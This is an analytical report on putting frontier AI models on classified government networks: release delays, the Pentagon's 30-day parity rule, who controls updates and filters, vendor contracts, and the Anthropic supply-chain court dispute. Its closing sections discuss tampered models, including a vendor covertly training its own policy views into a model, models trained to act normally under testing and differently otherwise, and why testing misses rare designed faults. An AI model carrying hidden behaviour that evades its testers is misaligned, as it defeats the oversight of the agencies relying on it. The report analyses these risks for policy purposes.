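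Amazon and Microsoft also run government clouds without an air gap, which provide a second comparison. AWS (2025) began offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of them, GovCloud, on 10 November 2025. The model had been available to commercial customers on Bedrock since September, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025). The lag to GovCloud was 42 days, and the government version of the same model reached the Secret-East region 12 days later. Anthropic and AWS may have prepared the two releases in parallel, so the 12 days don't measure how much delay the air gap added. Still, the 54-day lag to the classified network is less remarkable given the 42-day lag to a connected one.

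Other GovCloud cases range from no delay to about a year. *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (Washington Technology, June 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama 3 models had received authorization under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. All four were nearly a year old or older, and Anthropic had released the first Claude 4 models the month before. AWS offered Claude Fable 5.1 on GovCloud on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released it (AWS, 2026).

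That same-day release may be hard to repeat on a classified network. Anthropic applies extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever it offers Fable 5.1. A network that sends nothing back to the developer would need another way to meet those rules.

How long an agency waits for a model also depends on its cloud host. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates their arrival on GovCloud to 24 August. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced both, along with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, for Azure Government on 9 September. An agency tied to Microsoft's cloud waited 16 days longer for Terra and Luna than one using Amazon's, though neither cloud is isolated.

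Even on GovCloud, a model can be available before it is approved for sensitive work. AWS made GPT-5.4 generally available there on 3 June (AWS, 2026). In its newsletter for the second half of June, AWS announced that more Bedrock models, including some from OpenAI, had received authorization at IL4 and IL5 (AWS, 2026). A Pentagon office with sensitive data would have had to wait for that authorization.

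### What a delay costs in capability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8. When Microsoft announced the model for its Top Secret cloud, the best public model scored about 1.8 points higher. Although the network had received a version almost fourteen months old, it was still close to the frontier because GPT-4 had stayed near the top.

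Epoch found that since April 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. The table shows how many points behind a delay would leave a model, on average, at that rate.

| Release lag | Average cost at 15 points a year |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 points |
| 54 days | 2.2 points |
| 83 days | 3.4 points |
| 248 days | 10 points |
| 420 days | 17 points |

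If an isolated version arrived as late as GPT-4's did, it would now trail public models by about 17 points instead of 1.8. In Epoch's figures, that is the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. An Epoch update with data to 1 September 2026 gives a slightly slower rate of 14 points a year, which would make the gap 16 points.

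Developers now make models obsolete faster, which offsets some of the gain from hosts bringing them in faster. The frontier now moves 1.8 points in only about 44 days, so GPT-5.2, which arrived in 35 days, may have fallen nearly as far behind in that time as GPT-4 did in 420.

The gap also depends on which arrival date one counts. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had raised the best public score to 142.3. A user who first got access to GPT-4 in January 2025, when Microsoft reported the authorization, would have been 16.5 points behind rather than 1.8. A user who could choose GPT-4o on the same service would have trailed by somewhat less.

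These figures are averages, but the frontier moves in jumps, so a network can keep the same gap for six weeks and then fall several points further behind in a day. The index also measures general ability, which matters more for some tasks than others. An office that uses a model to reformat supply records may notice no difference after a five-point gain, but an office that looks for flaws in software may notice a gain of two points.

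### How often a network is behind

Suppose a new leading model comes out every T days and reaches the isolated network L days later. If L is less than T, the network lacks the leading model for the first L days of each cycle, or L/T of the time. With T = 49 and L = 30, that is 30/49, or about 61%.

This is an illustration, since real releases come at irregular intervals. It also assumes the network takes every leading model, whoever makes it. A network that uses only one developer's models, with a major release every 120 days, would lack that developer's newest model 25% of the time at the same 30-day lag. It would also lack the leading model whenever another company made it.

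| Release lag (with a new leader every 49 days) | Share of time behind |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 10% |
| 30 days | 61% |
| 35 days | 71% |
| 49 days or more | 100% |

Once the lag exceeds 49 days, the network never has the leading model, and a longer lag increases the number of releases it is missing. At 83 days, it is always at least one release behind, and two behind about 69% of the time.

Being behind 61% of the time produces only a small average gap. At 15 points a year, a 49-day cycle brings a gain of about 2 points, so a network that lacks this gain 61% of the time is 1.2 points behind on average, the same gap the earlier table gives for a 30-day delay. Whether that matters depends on the work, but it is much smaller than the 17-point gap from a 420-day lag.

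### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now uses the title Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy memorandum. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", the Department of War (2026) directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The ability to meet this schedule "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition."

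Hegseth ordered one office to make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days and told buyers to favor vendors who could support this. People often describe this as a rule that the Pentagon must run every new model within 30 days, but he did not order any command to install a particular version by then, and the memorandum has no penalty for lateness. Holland & Knight, a law firm, likewise treats model parity as a standard for evaluating bids in its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, and expects the standard to shift contract awards toward vendors who update often.

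It is also unclear which networks the rule covers. The passage calls for rapid updates "across all echelons", which refers to levels of command, not secrecy. Elsewhere the memorandum describes GenAI.mil as a project to give personnel access to leading models at all classification levels, so Hegseth probably meant to include classified networks. A separate classified annex may say more. The memorandum is addressed to the Pentagon's leaders, commands and agencies, which leaves out the CIA and the Energy Department's laboratories. Venado at Los Alamos could therefore run an old version for years without breaking the rule.

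"Deployed" isn't defined either. A host could claim to have deployed a model when it loads the files, or the office could count only models that officials have authorized and people can use. For GPT-4 on the Top Secret cloud, those two dates were about eight months apart.

A model's public release date is no longer simple to identify. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the model began rolling out to a limited set of organizations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and other customers were to follow over the next few days. The 30 days could start with either the limited or the wider release. The version on general sale also refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserves the full capabilities for a small group of testers. A military cyber unit would presumably want the fuller version, which has no public release date to count from.

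A similar question arises when a developer adapts a model for the military. Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026. If the deadline runs from the public release and tuning takes three weeks, testers and officials have nine days left. The department could instead count from the release of the tuned version, but a vendor could then comply with a model that was already several months old.

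The rule also does not fully match the reason given for it. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", but the 30-day limit applies to the delay after a model's release, not to the age of the model in use. If a developer releases a major model every 120 days and each one arrives 30 days after release, the Pentagon would meet its target every time, yet each model would be 150 days old, or about five months, when its successor arrived.

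There is little public evidence on compliance with the 30-day limit. GPT-5.2 is the only model with a known arrival date on a classified network after the memorandum, and it arrived 35 days after its public release. But 29 of those days had already passed when Hegseth signed, so it hardly tests the rule. ChatGPT's long delay in reaching GenAI.mil is a more troubling sign, since the limit surely applies to the department's main AI platform. However, no one has published which version went live there, so its release lag can't be calculated.

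The department should have better figures, because the memorandum requires monthly reports to the deputy secretary that include measures of deployment speed for its seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil. An official told Vincent at the August launch that the department was "moving at wartime speed", but gave no number of days.

### Speed against testing

Hegseth justified the deadline by arguing that military AI is a race. He wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. An opponent can use the newest commercial models on the day they come out. If American analysts get them a year later, the 17-point figure suggests they will work with much weaker tools.

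That is a stronger argument for avoiding a year's delay than for setting a 30-day limit. Waiting 60 days instead of 30 loses another 1.2 points on average, and many users would gain more from having any good model. The department told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete exercise order in six weeks with nine writers, Military Times reported. Such work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If the department's own account is accurate, the corps saved months using a platform whose only outside models at the time were Google's.

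Supporters of the deadline could reply that without one, nothing stops a 60-day wait from growing to 600 days. Officials who review a model can be blamed for approving a bad one but are rarely blamed for delay. GPT-4 took 674 days to reach a reported authorization, which suggests how long the process can run without a deadline. Microsoft also wrote that government customers had asked for faster access and that this had influenced the GPT-5.2 schedule. Microsoft has a product to sell, but the complaint is plausible.

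The main objection to the deadline is that it could leave too little time for testing, the step that is easiest to shorten without anyone noticing. The mission evaluation in the earlier example took 267 hours to grade. One specialist working 40 hours a week would miss the 30-day deadline by about two and a half weeks. Six specialists could meet it, but only if packaging, transfer, installation and security tests left them a little over a week. A team that starts on day 25 will be under pressure to test 200 prompts instead of 1,600, which is too few to detect a small difference.

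An agency that updates quickly also loses the chance to learn from any faults the public may find in the first weeks after a model's release.

Testing could start before the public release. AWS had Fable 5.1 ready on GovCloud the day it was released, so AWS must have received the model earlier. A developer could give cleared government testers the same early access, and the 30 days would then cover only the end of the testing. This works only if the developer finishes the model early enough. If it changes the weights in the week before release, the testers have to repeat at least some of their tests.

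The memorandum instead requires the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas including authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for rapid reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization rather than repeating the review. Holland & Knight expects testing and authorization to take less time as a result.

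Reciprocity can save weeks without losing much, since two offices that check the same model for the same weaknesses will mostly find the same things. But waiving a test leaves the problems it would have caught in the model when people start to use it. The memorandum gives officials a reason to treat a slow test as a barrier and sets no rule for how much testing is enough, although it contains no instruction to skip tests. The board's monthly meetings may also be too infrequent for the 30-day deadline, since a problem that comes up the day after a meeting could use up nearly all of that time unless someone escalates it.

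Procurement also puts pressure on the wrong party, because a vendor can deliver files on the first day but can't authorize their use. Judging vendors by deployment date may penalize them for delays caused by the department's own officials, but judging them by delivery date leaves out the months a model can spend waiting for approval.

The 30-day time limit is a bigger problem than the amount of testing. If a new leading model appears every 49 days, repeating the 267-hour evaluation for each of the seven or eight models a year would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Agencies have many kinds of work to test, and each would need its own evaluators. A permanent team with its prompts and grading rules ready could start the day a model arrives, but an agency that has to assemble testers for every release will probably miss the 30-day limit or cut the test short.

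## Who decides when a deployed model changes

No single person decides when a model on an isolated network changes, although Hegseth could tell his own department to hurry. Update control consists of seven powers, from proposing a version to changing a filter, and different parties may hold them. A developer can finish a better version and then wait months for an official to approve it. An official who urgently wants a fault corrected usually needs the developer's help.

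"Controlling" an update can mean having the physical ability, the contractual right or the legal authority to make it. Physical ability requires the files, a way to reach the machine and an account with enough privileges. A contractual right is something the other side has agreed to, and it may lose money or the contract if it breaks the agreement. Legal authority comes with an office, such as an official's authority to sign an authorization to operate. Someone can have one of these without another. For example, an administrator at a cloud company may be able to delete a model within a minute even if the contract forbids it, and an agency official may have full authority to approve a version that nobody has delivered.

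### The powers in three arrangements

The table compares a cloud company's isolated region, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos and a portable device with its own model. "Inferred" means the answer follows from who owns or runs the machine, not from a published document.

| Power | Host's isolated cloud region | Laboratory's own computer (Venado) | Local device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a version | Developer or host | OpenAI (inferred) | Developer or device maker (inferred) |
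| Approve it for use | Agency official | Unknown | Agency official (inferred) |
| Install it | Host | OpenAI, with Microsoft, for the first model; unknown for later ones | Unknown |
| Refuse it | Agency official, by withholding approval | Laboratory (inferred) | Agency (inferred) |
| Reverse it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retire it | Agency for its own use, host for every user (inferred) | Laboratory (inferred); OpenAI's rights unknown | Agency (inferred); developer's rights unknown |
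| Change filters and system prompt | Host (inferred), and sometimes the developer | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row lists the developer because OpenAI claims that power in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, cannot alter Claude once it is on a classified network.

The Venado column has the most gaps. Los Alamos National Laboratory said the purpose of its partnership with OpenAI was to install the company's "latest o-series models" on Venado. OpenAI wrote that it would work with Microsoft and deploy the model itself. These announcements leave open whether OpenAI has promised any later version, who would load it, and whether the company could demand the model back.

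Los Alamos has the machine that runs the model, so it can presumably switch the model off or decline a replacement. But having the weights on its own hardware may give the laboratory less control than it seems, because a developer can encrypt the weights and keep the key, or make the software stop working when a license expires. Whether OpenAI did either at Los Alamos is unknown.

All three cells for reversal are "unknown" because restoring an earlier version depends on whether someone kept the old files and whether that version is still approved. A host could keep every version it has installed if it has the storage, or delete each one to make room for the next.

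### When rights, access and authority don't match

If a contract lets a developer update its model at any time, but transfer and approval take three months, the old version keeps running for those three months. The developer can complain, hold back later versions or cancel the contract, but cancelling doesn't delete the weights the host already has. OpenAI writes that it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms, but someone with access to the machines would still have to turn the model off.

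Cleared staff on site can partly solve this problem. A developer's engineer with a security clearance could load an update by hand if the agency gave them an account with the right privileges. But the agency could close that account at any time, and the developer would have physical access only as long as the agency allowed it.

An agency has the opposite problem if it can refuse every update but cannot make one. If analysts have built their work around one version, the agency can keep that version and refuse its successor, at least while the host continues to run the old version. But the agency cannot fix a fault in the version it has. It must put up with the fault, restrict how people use the model, switch to another model or wait for the developer to fix it.

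Open models could change this, because their developers release the weights for anyone to modify, so an agency or its contractor can retrain them. But Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection, the open-model startup among the eight companies announced in May, had not yet publicly released a model. Many agencies would also lack the staff and hardware to retrain a model, so they would still depend on a supplier.

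The host can make some changes alone. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. On a network with 10,000 requests a day, 300 might score above 0.5 and 100 above 0.8. If the host raises the threshold to 0.8, another 200 requests a day reach the model. The version number and weights stay the same, so comparing them before and after would not reveal the change.

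It is less clear who can approve such a change. Under NIST's control on configuration changes, an agency decides which kinds of change need review. If it requires review for new model versions but not for filter thresholds, the host could alter the service considerably without asking an official. If it requires review for every change, a filter that wrongly blocks an urgent request may keep blocking it until the review is finished.

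Loosening a filter lets more requests through to the model, but the model may still refuse them because of its training. Removing that kind of refusal usually means changing the system prompt or retraining the model. An agency that wants fewer refusals may therefore need the host to loosen the filter and the developer to retrain the model.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has published more about its classified agreement than Google or xAI. It says the deployment is "cloud-only" and that it runs, and keeps "full discretion" over, the safety stack (the safeguards around the model). It can run and update classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers so the system can flag or block some of them. It also says it will not supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices, such as computers on board a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the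 government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

If this account is accurate, OpenAI can change some safeguards after deployment and has staff who may be able to install the changes. But the contract clauses the company quotes cover uses of the model, mainly surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions, not classifier updates, model versions or control of the safety stack. For those, outsiders have only OpenAI's summary, and "in the loop" could mean that a researcher can stop an update or only hears about it afterwards.

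Government records confirm part of the account. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. The government blacked out all the text in the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which may or may not contain the terms on updating safeguards.

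OpenAI had not finished building these safeguards when it announced the deal. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company would enforce its limits partly through technical systems it still planned to build. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing the New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. OpenAI would depend on any outside host to keep its safeguards running, but its statement doesn't name the cloud it would use or explain how the company and the host would divide the work.

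"Full discretion" probably also gives OpenAI less control on an isolated network than on a commercial service. OpenAI may be free to decide what a new classifier blocks, but an official may still have to approve the software before it goes onto the network, and would then control when the change happens. The published terms don't specify what happens if the two disagree, for example if OpenAI wants to tighten a filter during a military operation and the commander wants to wait.

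The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document that described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

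The record is less clear than either statement suggests. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew that confirmation, and days later said it was not the final one. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract with the same number. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading on "Mission Models", but the government blacked out that text too. The Pentagon clearly asked for fewer refusals at some point, but it is unknown whether OpenAI agreed to anything similar in different wording.

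The request matters for update control because it concerns what the developer builds, before filters and approvals apply. A customer that can specify how often the next version refuses has a strong form of the power to propose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to discuss weapons and classified reports, as Anthropic says of its Claude Gov models. The phrase fits both readings because it doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing.

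Critics have also doubted the limits on use. On 2 March OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using data bought from companies. It wrote that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead called for "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which may be easier to get. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the exclusion was in the contract at all. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. OpenAI says the signed agreement does contain the limits it announced, and Evans repeated this to Biddle in September.

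OpenAI also argues that later policy changes won't weaken those limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. The quoted text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023), but it bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", without specifying the date of those rules. Other parts of the contract may fix the date. If they don't, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy, without updating the model or signing a new contract.

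### Google's and xAI's terms

The reported terms of Google's agreement give the government more say over the safeguards. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the deal. According to that report, Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and the agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) separately confirmed with a source that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "all lawful use", but credited the term on filters to The Information, as did a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The evidence for that term is therefore a single report based on one unnamed source.

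Under this term, the government could propose changes to the settings, and Google would have to help make them. The reports don't specify whether "safety settings" includes refusals that come from training, which Google could reduce only by supplying a different model. They also don't specify how Google would provide this help. On an air-gapped system, it would have to send new files, send cleared staff or tell the operator what to change.

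Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, wrote publicly that the deal was "shameful", that Google "can't veto usage", and that the company had committed to changing filters on request (Fortune, 2026). More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to turn down all classified work, arguing that Google's own representatives couldn't know how the military used the technology on classified networks.

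The agreement reportedly states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that this wording has no legal weight, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it, according to The Decoder. A Google spokesperson replied that the contract extended an existing agreement from November and that the company still held that AI should not be used for those purposes. In that reply, the spokesperson did not say who may loosen Gemini's filters.

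There is a reasonable case for Google's terms, since filters made for the public can block legitimate government work and the agency knows its own work best. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that military officials told Reuters they should be free to use commercial AI in any way US law allows, without extra rules from the companies. Even Khlaaf, who worried about a model with few refusals, objected to private companies deciding questions of warfare that are a state's responsibility.

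The argument's weakness is that a filter sometimes makes up for a model fault that the developer knows about and the agency doesn't. Suppose a model gives unreliable answers about explosives, so its developer blocks the whole topic. An official who sees only the blocked requests may think the filter is too cautious and ask the developer to remove it. The reported terms require Google to help with the change, but it isn't known whether Google may delay the change to explain the risk.

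Even less is public about xAI. In February 2026, a defense official confirmed that the company had signed an agreement for Grok's use on classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The reported terms don't show who controls Grok's filters or who decides when a new version replaces the old one. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) wrote that it was unclear what xAI had told the Pentagon about Grok's safeguards, and whether the Pentagon had evaluated those assurances before reportedly giving Grok access to classified systems.

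The papers that Biddle described contain no "System Oversight" section for Google or xAI. This is weak evidence that the two companies have no such terms, because OpenAI's was the only contract for classified networks among the papers, and the government had not yet released Google's or xAI's.

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI, but Google got different ones if The Information's report is right. In her July letter, Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements announced in May. She also asked whether their terms were identical and how xAI's February terms compared, and set a deadline of 20 July. Most of her other questions were about surveillance, weapons and the choice of suppliers. She did not directly ask who may change a model or its filters after installation, though the full contracts might show this.

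### What the Pentagon's buying rules require

Congress was "far from passing military AI guardrails" in late April, according to Axios, so much of the question of who decides when a deployed model changes is left to contracts. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon's buyers what to put in those contracts, and he made no exception for classified systems.

In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered his acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. The eight agreements announced in May already had a similar phrase, "lawful operational use".

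This language covers what the military may do with a model but doesn't mention filters. A developer could accept it and still run a classifier that blocks some lawful requests. The Pentagon could answer that a technical block limits lawful use as much as a written policy does. OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards is hard to reconcile with that view, while Google's reported promise to adjust filters on request is consistent with it.

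The memorandum does not require vendors to give notice before a change or to explain what is different about a new version. An isolated network already protects an agency from overnight changes to the weights, but the agency's testers would still benefit from knowing what the developer changed. If they knew that a new version had extra training in Arabic, for instance, they could start by testing translation. A notice rule would matter most for filters and system prompts, which someone with access can change from inside the network in minutes.

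Agencies get little help in keeping an older version either. Hegseth's 30-day rule favors vendors with the latest models, but he gave no office a right to stay on a version that suits its work. He also ordered the department to measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and to base "future resourcing and deprecation" mainly on the results. An old version with a few dozen specialist users could lose its funding even if no other model serves them as well.

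The memorandum goes further on dependence on a single supplier. Program managers who buy AI must insist on modular systems, whose components another company can connect or replace without the main contractor's help. The War Department said one aim of its May agreements was to prevent "AI vendor lock". The month before, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

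The power to refuse an update is more useful to an agency that has a second supplier. An agency with only one approved model has to accept the new version, keep the old one or go without. If another company's model is ready on the same network, the agency can reject a bad update and move its users to that model. This works only if the agency keeps testing the alternative and maintains prompts and software for it, which costs money even when nobody uses it. Neither modular design nor a second contract lets the agency repair a closed model itself.

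## The court dispute over a supplier's power to alter or stop a model

An agency that can't repair its own model has to trust the supplier to do it honestly. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared that it no longer trusted Anthropic and excluded it as a "supply chain risk", partly because it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which issued opposing rulings. The cases produced sworn evidence on whether a developer can reach a model inside a classified network.

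The cases arose from a dispute over contract terms. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to concede, and he ordered the designation that day.

Hegseth used two supply chain laws against Anthropic, so there were two cases. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, challenges under the broader law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law in a district court in California, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case.

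The government claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during an operation, that the company could deliver a tampered update, and that its training could make Claude refuse a task. Each claim needs different evidence. As the cases went on, the government shifted its emphasis from the first claim to the other two.

### Interference during an operation

Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology", or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if the company felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation.

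A developer would need a connection to the machine, software inside the network that obeyed its commands, or a person with access to interfere with a model on an isolated network. Lin found that the government's record did not describe any of these, even in general terms. Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But new data changes a model's weights only if someone retrains it, and Anthropic had no way to train the copy on the Pentagon's network.

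Michael wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain" during the negotiations. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. Such a rule could delay an operation if commanders followed it, but Anthropic could not have stopped a commander who ignored it, because the company could not see or block the prompts.

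Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software vendors. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account that paraphrases the speakers, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, told Lin at a hearing on 30 July that the details were not suitable for the public record. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the operation. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

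In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

Anthropic's main evidence was Ramasamy's declaration, which also describes how the Pentagon tests new models. He stated that models on the Pentagon's systems are static, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The company's chief science officer submitted a second declaration. Anthropic made the same argument to the D.C. Circuit, saying it had no "kill switch", Axios reported.

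Anthropic executives made both declarations, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the machines, so they were well placed to find any remote connection. Michael said the department was auditing its Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed to have found any. This makes the evidence on remote access much stronger than a company's usual description of its own product.

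The government eventually dropped its claim about real-time access to deployed models. In a filing alongside its summary judgment briefs, it wrote that such access "is not [the Department of War's] true concern". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government also abandoned the claim in the Washington case. Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access, and called the fear of interference during an operation "entirely unfounded".

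Her finding covers Claude on the Pentagon's systems and may not apply to other suppliers' models. If OpenAI's account of its agreement is accurate, the company may be better able to affect a model in use than Anthropic was, and the Pentagon agreed to that arrangement.

### A tampered update

With live interference ruled out, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could act before delivery and "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. An air gap offers little protection against this, because the agency or its host would carry the altered model across the boundary themselves, and the changes would work without any later signal from Anthropic.

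At the July hearing, Harlow argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specifications, but can't inspect a large AI model like Claude that way. He added that the department needs the latest models, and that each new one gives the supplier another chance to add a guardrail without telling anyone.

Lin asked how this differed from buying drones, since any new shipment could contain software that makes a drone destroy itself. Harlow answered that AI models are so large and opaque that the department can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, or even ordinary software. That description is fair, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

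The government therefore needed a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. Harlow cited Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses, the executive's question about the operation, the company's public account of the negotiations, and an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leaders. He argued that together these made it reasonable to ask whether Anthropic was still a partner.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the two restrictions had always been part of the company's terms and that the government knew it. Parloff reported that Mongan also argued that a real saboteur would never take a public stand over usage limits, but would promise the Pentagon anything and then sabotage the model in secret. This is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic was secretly working for an enemy, but a weaker one against the possibility that a company with strong views on surveillance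 would train those views into its next model and think it was doing the right thing.

Anthropic's evidence on updates mostly described procedure. Anthropic said it can only supply a complete new model, which others test before the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate. She also reasoned that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon could decline any future model it distrusted.

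Lin found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotaged software. In February Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. On 4 March, two days after writing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Neither man would likely have sought more of Anthropic's models if he believed the company might sabotage them. Lin concluded that the government had no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage.

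### Whether testing would catch a tampered model

Lin found that the government had failed to answer Anthropic's evidence on testing, not that the tests would catch a tampered model. That evidence was awkward for the Pentagon to rebut, because it would have had to argue that its own testing was poor.

Testing can easily find some problems. If a model refuses one in every hundred prompts about a certain kind of work, an evaluation with 1,600 such prompts should produce about 16 refusals, so testers will almost certainly notice the problem. Test results also stay valid for longer on an air-gapped network because the weights don't change after installation. If the fingerprint of the installed files matches that of the tested files, the agency is running the model it tested.

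Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault affects a share p of an agency's prompts at random, and testers always recognize it when they see it, the chance of missing it in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 1,600 test prompts reveal the fault | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 80% | about 3,000 |
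| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.6% | about 300,000 |

On a network with 10,000 requests a day, a fault that affects one prompt in 100,000 would appear about once every ten days. Specialists who spend five minutes on each answer would need about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work for one person, to have a 95% chance of seeing it in advance. Software could grade many of the answers, but only if someone could first describe what a bad answer looks like.

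Even these figures are optimistic for deliberate tampering, because a saboteur would design the fault to escape testing. Researchers have trained models that behave normally in standard tests but differently under conditions the testers did not try. Methods for detecting such behavior are improving, but none can yet prove that a large model is free of it.

Testers may also see a bad answer and mistake it for one of the ordinary errors language models make. A tampered model that sometimes mistranslates an intercepted message could look like a mediocre translator. If it mistranslated no more often than the previous version, testers would have little reason to investigate.

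The air gap limits what a tampered model could do. The model has no connection for sending secrets back to its maker or receiving new instructions, so the main remaining dangers are wrong answers, refusals and harmful actions inside the network. The danger from harmful actions depends on what the agency lets the model do. A model that only drafts summaries for an analyst can do less damage than one that runs commands on other computers.

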